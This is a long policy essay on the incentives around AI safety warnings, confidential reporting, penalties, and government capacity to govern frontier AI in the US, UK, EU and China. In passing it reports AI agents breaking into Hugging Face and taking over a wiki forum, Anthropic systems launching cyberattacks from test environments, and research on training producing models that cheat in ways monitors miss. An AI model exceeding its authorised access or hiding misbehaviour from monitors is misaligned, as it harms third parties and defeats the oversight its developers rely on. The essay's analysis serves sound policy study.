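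Moving early is worth 10 to the rival if the other developer is advanced and nothing if it is not. Accelerating reduces the rival's payoff by 3, and by another 3 if the danger is real, because an accident would hurt both companies. After a warning, the rival therefore gains a net 4 by accelerating if the developer is advanced and loses 6 if it is not. It breaks even if it thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer is advanced. Before it hears anything, it would expect to lose 1.4 by accelerating, so it keeps to its plan.

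A warning gives the rival a reason to slow down, because it proves there is danger, and a reason to speed up, because it hints that the developer has made progress. In this example, the second reason is stronger. If every developer with evidence published it, 70% of the warnings would come from advanced developers, and the rival would accelerate after each one.

### Why advanced developers stay silent more often

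An advanced developer loses 3 if the rival accelerates, because it has a valuable lead to protect, while any other developer loses only 1. Suppose a developer's private return from warning is 4, which combines its own benefit from a lower risk of accidents with any outside reward, such as good publicity or a subsidy. The developer will warn if this return exceeds the cost of publishing plus its expected loss from the rival's reaction.

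If the rival never accelerated after a warning, a third of each group would warn, so 70% of warnings would come from advanced developers and the rival would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, only 8% of advanced developers with evidence would warn, compared with 25% of the others. Advanced developers would then account for 44% of warnings, and the rival would do better to keep to its plan. The outcome lies between these extremes, with the rival accelerating after 60.6% of warnings. This leads 18.2% of advanced developers with evidence to warn, and 28.3% of the others. At those rates, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced developers, so the rival is indifferent between accelerating and keeping to its plan.

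Two developers with the same evidence can therefore behave differently. With a publishing cost of 3, the less advanced one will warn and the more advanced one will stay silent. The rival's reaction means defenders get fewer warnings from both groups, but the loss is greater from the more advanced developers.

The table gives this case and two variations, one with a higher return and one in which developers can also report confidentially to defenders.

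| | Return of 4, public warnings only | Return of 7, public warnings only | Return of 4, confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers with evidence that report it | 18.2% | 33.3% | 31.3% (21.0% publicly, 10.3% in confidence) |
| Other developers with evidence that report it | 28.3% | 50.0% | 32.6%, all publicly |
| Share of public warnings from advanced developers | 60.0% | 60.9% | 60.0% |
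| Public warnings after which the rival accelerates | 60.6% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.0244 | +0.0767 | −0.1593 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because Ding chose the inputs and nobody has estimated them for real companies. The changes in risk are small even within the example, where the chance of an accident without any warnings is 3.6%. The example is useful for its reasoning, which shows how a policy that produces more warnings can also increase risk.

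### Rewards for warning

In the example, the return is 0.75 with no outside reward, and warnings lower the overall risk by 0.0202 points. Warnings help most when a modest reward raises the return to about 2.5, where they lower the risk by 0.0394 points. If a larger reward pushes the return past 4.95, warnings increase the risk. Raising the return from 4 to 7 brings in nearly twice as many warnings, but the rival then accelerates after every one, which adds more risk than the defenders' work removes.

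An official who judged a reward scheme by the quality of the warnings could easily miss this, and would have to look at what rivals did after each warning to notice it. Each warning would still be accurate. The share of warnings from advanced developers would also stay at 60% up to a return of 6.6, because the rival accelerates more often as the reward rises, which deters just enough advanced developers from warning to keep the share constant.

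Ding shows that voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident if the developer gets no outside reward for issuing them. The developer would suffer in an accident too, so it won't warn if it expects the rival's haste to add more danger than the defenders remove. Critics of the Mythos announcement argued that a frightening warning is good marketing. If so, the marketing value is an outside reward, and it could lead a developer to publish a warning that makes everyone less safe. Ding's result also fails if the warning protects the developer's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people.

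If the return is very low, a second outcome is possible in which no developer warns. Each stays silent because it expects its rival to treat any warning as proof of a lead. Ding argues that this silence should not last, because less advanced developers have more to gain by warning, so the rival should assume that an unexpected warning came from one of them.

These results depend most on two assumptions. One is that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced developers would have less reason to keep quiet. The other is that the rival learns about the developer's progress only from the warning. If the rival already knew the developer was advanced, the warning would only make it certain of the danger. Its expected gain from accelerating would fall from about 5.1 to 4, so it would have no new reason to hurry. Real companies also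 learn about each other from products, benchmark results and former employees. But real warnings often reveal more than Ding's do. Anthropic published Mythos's test scores alongside its warning, so competitors did not have to guess how advanced it was.

### When rivals are safer knowing less

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that knowing a competitor's position can raise risk. In their model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

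The paper's formulas give the risk of disaster for two teams with capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, each of which regards the other's success as no better than a disaster. The risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, so a dangerous team wins only if both are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut safety if they are close in capability, and close contests are more common than contests between two weak teams.

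The result depends on how hostile the teams are. Suppose that a rival's success is only half as bad as a disaster and capabilities range from 0 to 0.5. The risk is then 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if everything is public, so openness is safer. The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, which makes even a tiny advantage worth sacrificing safety for.

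*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaced that rule with one in which luck also affects who wins. In its model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead makes victory much more likely. In the paper's main example, the switch comes roughly when a lead of 0.1 in the score gives a 65% chance of winning. If luck matters more than that, openness is safer on balance, because teams that discover a wide gap compete less and teams that discover a narrow one have less to gain from cutting safety. Secrecy may therefore be more valuable late in a race, when everyone knows what to build, than early on.

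Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases illustrate both effects but don't test the theory. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which proved that it was narrowly ahead in space, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within months. That autumn the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exaggerated his country's production of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping that the Americans would give up, but they built more. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure of the true Soviet position might have prevented this build-up. An AI developer that exaggerates its model's powers in a safety warning may likewise provoke a competitor into chasing a lead that doesn't exist.

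Players in both of these models cannot control what their competitors know, whereas developers in Ding's model choose whether to issue a warning. Because advanced developers with something to hide may stay silent, other developers' warnings are a weaker sign of progress and provoke rivals less.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, conclude that openness about progress helps rival AI firms sustain mutual restraint. They model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. The further the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, the higher the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, the leading firm slows down voluntarily, and at intermediate levels either pattern can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when each firm sees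 the other's progress only after a delay, as when a company uses an AI model internally for months before releasing it. A firm that abandons restraint can then build a larger lead before the other responds.

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Ding largely because their models assume different periods of interaction between companies. Ding's rival makes a single decision, so news of progress can only tempt it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other indefinitely, and each can risk slowing down only if it would soon notice the other speeding up. Developers that want to coordinate the pace of AI development would therefore need to know how capable each other's internal models are, though that knowledge could provoke a rival that does not intend to slow down. If every company regularly reported its internal capabilities, warnings would reveal little new to competitors, and developers would have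 less reason to withhold them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they see themselves losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired players chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Among 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to make unsafe choices more likely, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

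The result fits Ding's assumption that news of a rival's lead encourages haste. But Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons, and the data did not support their preregistered hypotheses. The players also saw the state of the race directly, whereas developers have to infer it, and the players had no boards, lawyers or safety staff to restrain them.

### Confidential reports

To keep rivals from reading a warning, a developer could send it only to defenders. On Ding's figures, a rule requiring developers to publish every dangerous finding would make the rival accelerate each time and raise accident risk by 0.2 points. A rule requiring them to report every such finding in confidence would lower the risk by 0.6 points, if nothing leaked and defenders could do as much as they could after a public warning.

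A confidential report usually reaches fewer defenders. In the last column of the table, it lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3, and the developer's return is 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced developer that reports confidentially gives up 0.25 but avoids any risk of losing 3 to a rival that accelerates. If the rival accelerated after more than one in twelve public warnings, every advanced developer would switch to confidential reports. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced developers, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. The rival therefore ends up accelerating after one in twelve public warnings, or 8.3%. Two thirds of the reports from advanced developers remain public, so much of the channel's effect comes from those developers being able to use it, even when they don't.

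*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposes such a system for the United States. Developers and independent researchers would report dangerous capabilities to a government coordinator, which would pass the important reports to agencies that could respond before the public heard of them. In one scenario, a company finds halfway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. Officials verify the finding, and agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. This outcome rests on an optimistic assumption about how fast people install repairs.

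Rival AI developers already have a confidential channel for sharing safety and security information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes an agreement that its members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, signed in March 2025. They share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", which recipients may use only for safety and security purposes. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared all three kinds of information.

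That arrangement is useful for repairing a weakness that several models share, but much less suitable for a warning that would reveal a lead. The limits on use can stop a recipient from copying a technique into a product. But if an executive learns that a competitor's model can do something new, the limits can hardly stop them from starting a training run earlier, and nobody could easily prove why they did so.

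A channel meant to exclude competitors may still reach them, because some are also defenders. Google and Microsoft, for example, were among the first partners to receive Mythos, and both develop their own AI models. A company could limit what competitors learn by telling its partners about particular flaws without giving them the model that found those flaws.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that government agencies could keep reports confidential and pass anonymised findings to other developers that might benefit. Anonymising works well in an industry with thousands of firms, but there are so few frontier developers that a competitor could often guess which one had written the report. An agency might do better to wait until several companies had reported the same capability before sharing the finding, though the delay would leave other developers unprepared.

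Another drawback of confidential reports is that the public and most researchers cannot learn from them. They also make a developer's public silence harder to interpret. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold a compulsory confidential log of evaluation results, so that somebody independent could compare what developers found with what they chose to announce.

### Whether penalties teach developers to hide failures

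A developer may also keep quiet because it fears punishment. Suppose it discovers that its agents have broken into another company's systems. If it reports this, it pays a fine of 5. If it says nothing, there is a 25% chance that someone else finds out, and it then pays the same fine. Silence costs it 1.25 on average, so a company that cares only about money will say nothing. To make reporting the less expensive choice, a regulator could raise the fine for concealed failures above 20. It could instead cut the fine for prompt reports to 1, and a fine of just over 4 for concealment would then be enough. Better detection would also reduce the fine needed for concealment, just as it does for broken promises.

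Abolishing the fine for reported failures would encourage even more reports, but it would give developers less reason to prevent the failures. Requiring developers to compensate victims could preserve some of that incentive, and reporting a failure would still cost them less than if they also had to pay the full fine.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model of AI training to show that penalising systems whenever a monitor catches them cheating can produce systems that cheat in ways the monitor misses. The model is not evidence about how developers respond to fines, because companies do not learn through millions of automatically scored trials. Hochberg closes by arguing that companies should report incidents, near misses and attempted repairs to an independent body, because they hold nearly all the data on their failures and decide what to disclose.

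Hochberg cites a review from 2000 that estimated that 50–96% of adverse events in medicine went unreported, so even a profession with a strong duty of care can leave most failures unrecorded. Fear of punishment may not have been the main cause, since busy staff may also fail to recognise an error or lack the time to write it up.

The record in AI is incomplete too. *Deviant Machines* (2026) borrows the term "dark figure" from criminology, where it means the crimes missing from official statistics. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. Outside researchers at Transluce later found agent activity from March, two months before the earliest activity previously known. A penalty for reported failures may make such gaps worse, because it discourages companies from looking for failures as well as from reporting them.

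OpenAI's recent experience shows the pressures on a company that does disclose. In September, The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026) reported that the company had promised to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that by early October the company had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity and its legal risks were growing. In November California sued the company over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls OpenAI's statements about the attack "self-serving". It also cites OpenAI's own statement that it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control as a sign of "alarming gaps" in the company's security and monitoring.

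Lawyers at other companies will probably notice that an admission can be used in a complaint. But the lawsuit is a poor example of a state punishing honesty, because California is suing over inadequate safeguards and misleading assurances. OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret either, since Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own agents. Developers are more tempted to hide a failure that has no outside victim. When the press revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over an obscure German wiki forum, the company's leaders had reportedly known for weeks.

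Aviation offers a way to combine a duty to report with protection for those who do. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to European rules that make some reports compulsory, require officials to remove identifying details, and generally protect the person who reports from punishment, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate violations. This protection is easier to apply to a pilot who admits a mistake than to a company that earned money by taking a risk, so an AI version might protect employees fully and their employers only in part.

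*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours, which reduce the penalties for a firm that finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Serious violations and firms acting in bad faith would not qualify. The Frontier Model Forum warns that firms will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or lawsuits. Its members would benefit from lighter penalties, but the warning is consistent with the financial incentive that fines create.

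A safe harbour is also an outside reward for reporting, so Ding's results apply to it. If it covers only public warnings about dangerous capabilities, developers will issue more of them, but rivals may accelerate in response. If it covers confidential reports equally, the reward does not make the rival in Ding's example more likely to accelerate. The rival accelerates after 8.3% of public warnings whatever the size of the reward, because an advanced developer still loses only 0.25 by reporting confidentially.

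## How governments show their capacity to govern AI

A confidential safety report is useful only if the agency that receives it has staff who understand it and the power to act on it. Outsiders find both hard to judge. A minister can announce an AI policy as easily as a company can announce a safety framework, so people look at what the government has committed to carrying out the policy.

Companies mainly want to know who will decide about their next model, by what standard and how quickly. Citizens want to know whether officials would notice a dangerous model and could stop it. Other states want to know whether the government could make its companies keep international commitments. All three groups look at the government's legal powers, technical staff, access to models, budget, enforcement record and consistency over time.

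Some signs of a government's capacity to govern AI are harder to fake than others. A government can publish a strategy within weeks, but it may need years to recruit people who can test a frontier model, and it has to pay them every year. An enforcement record is closer to an index, meaning a sign that is hard to manipulate, because a government would struggle to invent a fine that a company has paid. A record with no enforcement actions is ambiguous, because companies may be obeying the rules or nobody may be checking.

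### Laws without inspectors and institutes without powers

A law, like a developer's promise, loses force when breaches go undetected. Suppose skipping required tests saves a developer 5 and carries a fine of 50. If nobody in government can tell a serious test from a superficial one, the government may catch only one offender in fifty. The expected fine is then 1, which is less than the developer saves by skipping the tests. Such a law is poor evidence of what developers will do, though it is still some evidence of what legislators want.

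An institute with experts but no powers may discover that a model would help someone build a weapon, and the developer may release it anyway. If developers can also refuse to show the institute their next model, its staff have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one. Outsiders can infer that the government would probably hear of a danger, but not that it could do anything about it.

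A government may have laws and experts but still lack access to the AI model it needs to examine. In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos. The EU lost that access days later, when the US government barred foreigners from using the model, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's power to demand access under its AI Act began only that August, and it is unclear whether an American company could comply if the US government forbade it to.

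### The British, American and European offices

The UK has an AI Security Institute and the EU has an AI Office. The American counterpart is a small center in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The British and European staff figures in the table are from 2025 and come from the offices themselves.

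| | UK AI Security Institute | US center (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | None over developers | None over developers | Can demand information, evaluate models and, since August 2026, seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A small team that has lost people | More than 125 in all, many of them in policy or research funding |
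| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, under agreements with companies | A legal right, still largely untried |
| Budget | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Enforcement record | None, as it is not a regulator | None, as it is not a regulator | Very short, because the power to fine is new |
| Consistency | One change of name and focus, in 2025 | Two changes of name, and two directors lost in 2026 | Same name since 2024 |

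The British institute shows its capacity best through its published work. Its tests of Mythos Preview gave outsiders a measure of the model's danger that did not come from Anthropic. But expertise doesn't guarantee that the institute can control the systems it tests. In *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, Leicht mentions that Anthropic's systems have launched cyberattacks from inside the institute's testing environments.

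The American center looks weakest on almost every point, although most frontier developers are American. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The center has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director.

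Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen, and a larger budget would improve the center's capacity but wouldn't make its findings more credible. If it resumed publishing, and some of its reports embarrassed a company the White House favours, outsiders would have a reason to trust its other reports.

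The center does have support. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would make the center harder for a president to abolish. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money.

A shortage of expert staff limits the EU's capacity to govern AI more than a lack of legal powers does. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that both the EU and the United States are struggling to hire AI experts, partly because companies can pay many times a government salary. In the EU, slow procedures and political pressure to balance the nationalities of staff make hiring even harder. The AI Office can legally demand a developer's test results, but they will be of little use without staff who can find flaws in them.

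### What the new names communicated

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. With this change, the government signalled to companies which harms it would look for. The change did not reduce the institute's ability to look for those harms, and arguably freed staff to work on the most severe ones.

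In June 2025 the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", as MeriTalk reported. In a Harvard Kennedy School commentary, Carvao (2025) called the statement somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick also wanted the center to uphold national security standards. FedScoop found that the center's main role was more or less unchanged.

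An office is easy to rename, so a change in its duties is better evidence than a new name. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists among the center's new duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The center would thus both test American models for danger and argue against other countries' rules for them. A foreign regulator who receives a reassuring test result from the center has to consider whether its opposition to foreign rules influenced the result.

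The center's latest name is less informative. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the whole executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", in recognition of what the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page calls the technology's "limitless promise". The order shows the president's enthusiasm, but it applied to every agency, so the new name is not evidence about the center's work in particular.

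### The American reversals of 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, developers may volunteer to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The order states that nothing in these provisions authorises a mandatory licence. After lobbying, officials had reportedly cut the review period from 90 days.

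The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that Trump had not defined the models in question or provided new money, and that the system could miss important models if a major developer declined to take part. It also pointed out that he had given the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, while the Commerce Department, whose center had the existing agreements to test models, was only to be consulted.

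Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

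Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also said that the US government had spent weeks helping to test these safeguards before the launch. If so, either officials had since learned something new, or the people who wrote the letter disagreed with the testers or had not asked them. Nobody outside the government could tell which, and each explanation implies something different about the government's competence.

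The order did not strictly break Trump's promise of ten days earlier, because the government used its existing powers over exports rather than the new voluntary system, but this distinction probably reassured few companies.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic on the risks had "yielded significant progress". Four days later he lifted the remaining controls. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to additional safeguards, while Bove (2026) reports Lutnick's explanation that the government had been ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests. Alignment with a country's interests is so vague a demand that developers would find it harder to plan for than a demand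 for better safeguards.

According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of its own new model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 partners, and the government had approved each of them by name. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". It released the model to the public on 9 July, after what Quartz (2026) describes as the administration's approval.

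OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Leicht argues that developers now obey informal requests because they fear what officials might otherwise do, and that none dares to test whether the government has the authority it implies. This makes the government look powerful, but it also leaves the limits of its power unknown, since no court has had to rule on them.

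In August the White House finished the voluntary testing framework that Trump had ordered, but a month later it had still not published it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Some of the tests should stay secret because a hostile state could learn from them. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing how long a review takes or how a company can appeal.

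On 29 September, Trump praised the AI companies for policing themselves when they signed the Joint Commitment. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology and rejected calls for guardrails. Within four months, the same administration had promised not to license models, removed two from the market, individually approved the customers for a third, and told the industry to police itself.

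### Whether governments should decide case by case

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, criticised this volatility in early July. It argued that unpredictable decisions confuse markets and deter investors, and that restricting a model just before release does not slow development of the next one. Shutting out foreigners also excluded allied governments' safety institutes, which weakened the shared evidence that countries would need in a crisis.

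Unpredictable bans can also make developers less careful. Suppose extra safeguards cost a developer $3 million and a ban costs it $10 million. If one government bans half of all poorly protected models and a tenth of well protected ones, the safeguards reduce the developer's expected loss from a ban by $4 million, which is more than they cost. If another government bans 30% of both kinds, the safeguards don't reduce that loss at all. When the two kinds are equally common, both governments ban the same number of models, but only the first gives developers a reason to invest in safety.

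There is still a good case for flexibility. Nobody can list in advance every dangerous thing a new model might do, and a legislature may need years to correct a mistake. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind a leading system, so the threshold would already have been out of date.

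The June ban may also have worked, in a narrow sense. Officials had a concern, the company added safeguards, and customers abroad regained access to the model in less than three weeks. A slower procedure might have left a real weakness open for longer. The government never published what had been wrong with the old safeguards, so it is uncertain how much they improved.

Winter and Bullock recommend a different kind of flexibility, in which legislators set the purpose and limits of a rule and an agency updates the details, such as which models it covers. A company that disagreed with a decision would then at least know who had made it and on what grounds. In June the officials chose their own grounds and kept them private. Even Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as it did so through a transparent process set out in law.

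Leicht thinks the present system will be hard to replace because each intervention responds to a real danger. Intelligence officials who see a model first can also delay it by taking longer over their tests, without formally refusing anything. Leicht therefore wants Congress to legislate soon and outside evaluators to become so good at testing that the government has less excuse for keeping the work secret. Outsiders could then compare two sets of results.

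### China's registration rules, governance plans and tests

China regulates AI services much more directly. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the Chinese public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Officials can inspect providers, which must explain their training data and algorithms on request. The regulator announced that 302 generative AI services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

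The regulator has legal powers and staff who use them, and companies wait for its permission. This is strong evidence of administrative capacity, but weaker evidence that the regulator can manage catastrophic risk, because much of the assessment concerns what a chatbot says. The rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that undermines the state. They also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so a developer could use a dangerous system internally without registering it under these rules.

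Labelling rules followed in September 2025. Providers must put hidden data in the files of AI-generated text, images, sound and video, and add a noticeable label where the content might mislead people. Online platforms must look for the hidden data and warn users about suspected AI content. Foreign observers can check some of this by looking at Chinese platforms, but they can't check a security assessment that way. A missing label is hard to interpret, though, because users can remove labels and the platform may not have detected the content.

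China's official plans cover a wider range of dangers. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposes a system for testing and evaluating AI risks and sharing information about threats. Because the plan is addressed to the whole world, it is better evidence of what Beijing wants to be seen supporting than of what its own agencies will do. A framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, is more specific. It has a separate tier for advanced systems, beginning near 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own.

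The testing work most like the British institute's comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. In July 2025 they published a risk management framework with two thresholds, a "yellow line" and a "red line". A model below the yellow line can be used normally, one between the lines needs extra safeguards and approval, and one that crosses the red line should not be developed further or released until its makers have reduced the danger. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of risk, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, deception, and self-replication. None crossed a red line, but most were above the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people.

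GCSP's article describes the laboratory as requiring such tests before release, but the laboratory can require them only of itself, because it has no authority over companies such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. It also builds models, so its framework resembles a developer's voluntary safety policy more than a regulation. The framework does show that China has people who can run these tests. The Cyberspace Administration can refuse a service, and if it made the laboratory's tests a condition of registration, China would combine the ability to test models with the power to block them, which the British and American offices do not.

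### Building capacity before regulating

Winter and Bullock argue that democratic governments should prepare to regulate AI before they decide how strictly to do it, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They start from the possibility that AI will transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows which dangers it will bring, but a technology with such military importance will eventually get some government oversight. Because institutions take years to build, a government that waits for an unmistakable danger will have to regulate in a hurry, and probably badly.

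They would therefore spend heavily now on testing, recruitment, secure information-sharing and whistleblower protection, and avoid strict rules on development for the time being. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the burden on companies could be very small. They estimate, for example, that a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

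Advocates of spending argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth funding if it might improve so large a transition. This is persuasive about money, since a hundred good testers cost little by the standards of a national budget. But they also want governments to devote almost unlimited political effort, and there the argument is less persuasive. A legislature that uses its one chance in a session to fund an institute may not return to pass a safety law.

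One objection is that officials with new capacity will find reasons to use it, or will turn it against their opponents. In response, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals, and they cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example of the danger. They argue that a team that is good at testing models makes citizens safer without making it much easier for a government to threaten them. The June export order, issued two months after their essay, supports their caution about emergency powers, because the government was able to stop a model long before it had a settled way of testing one.

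A harder objection is that a government's ability to test AI won't reassure people unless it also commits to acting on the results. If a government has excellent testers but hasn't said which results would make it act, citizens and companies can't tell whether or when it will intervene. After the White House signing, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. On this view, better testing without a commitment to act would only give the public a more accurate description of the risks.

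The British institute can't block a model, but its results helped software makers judge how urgently they needed to prepare for Mythos. Being able to test models also makes a government's later commitments more believable. For example, a threat to ban any model that can attack a well-defended network has little credibility if the government can't measure whether a model can do this.

However, the objection is right about timing. Winter and Bullock accept that strict rules may become necessary once severe dangers appear, but they don't say when preparation should end. A government that dislikes regulation can therefore keep preparing indefinitely, and after an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, people will disagree about whether it is time for strict rules or more evidence is needed.

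One of their own suggestions, conditional rules that take effect only if a stated event occurs, would help with this. A legislature could decide now that developers will need independent approval for new models as soon as government testers find a particular ability in any of them. Companies would bear no burden until then, and everyone would know what to expect. Like developers' own staff, the testers would come under pressure not to find the ability, so they would need protection from ministers and companies.

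The rule would also have to outlast the government that made it. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, which also ended the proposed reporting rule. A statute is much harder to undo. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and the slowness that makes an AI law hard to pass would also make it hard for a later Congress to repeal.

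## How states signal restraint to rival states

When a government shows that it can test, restrict and use advanced AI, other states have to consider what it would do with the technology if it pulled far ahead of them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest discuss how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They use "restraint" to mean being able to overwhelm another country and deciding not to, and they don't propose that the United States give up its lead.

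### Why a leading state might want to reassure its rivals

States most fear that a rival will gain what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Powerful AI might provide this advantage through new weapons, devastating cyberattacks or expertly designed influence campaigns.

Such an advantage may not be possible. To dominate a nuclear power safely, a state would have to destroy or stop almost all of its rival's weapons before they could do unacceptable damage. Patell and Guest cite several analysts who think this would be extremely hard. But the risk of war depends on what rivals believe. A government that expected to lose its independence might attack while it still could, even at some risk of nuclear escalation. Researchers disagree about how likely such an attack is. A frightened government might also neglect safety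 in its hurry to catch up, as a company might.

American companies build the most advanced models, but rival states may see little difference between those companies and the US government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Rivals gained more reason to take this view in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

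Patell and Guest argue that reassuring rivals would benefit the United States too, since even a war it won would be terribly expensive. This is their reply to Americans who may regard any reassurance as a concession to an adversary. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. But Patell and Guest's definition of restraint covers only threats to a country's existence, so a rival could fully believe a promise of restraint and still fear that the United States would use AI to dictate terms on trade or Taiwan.

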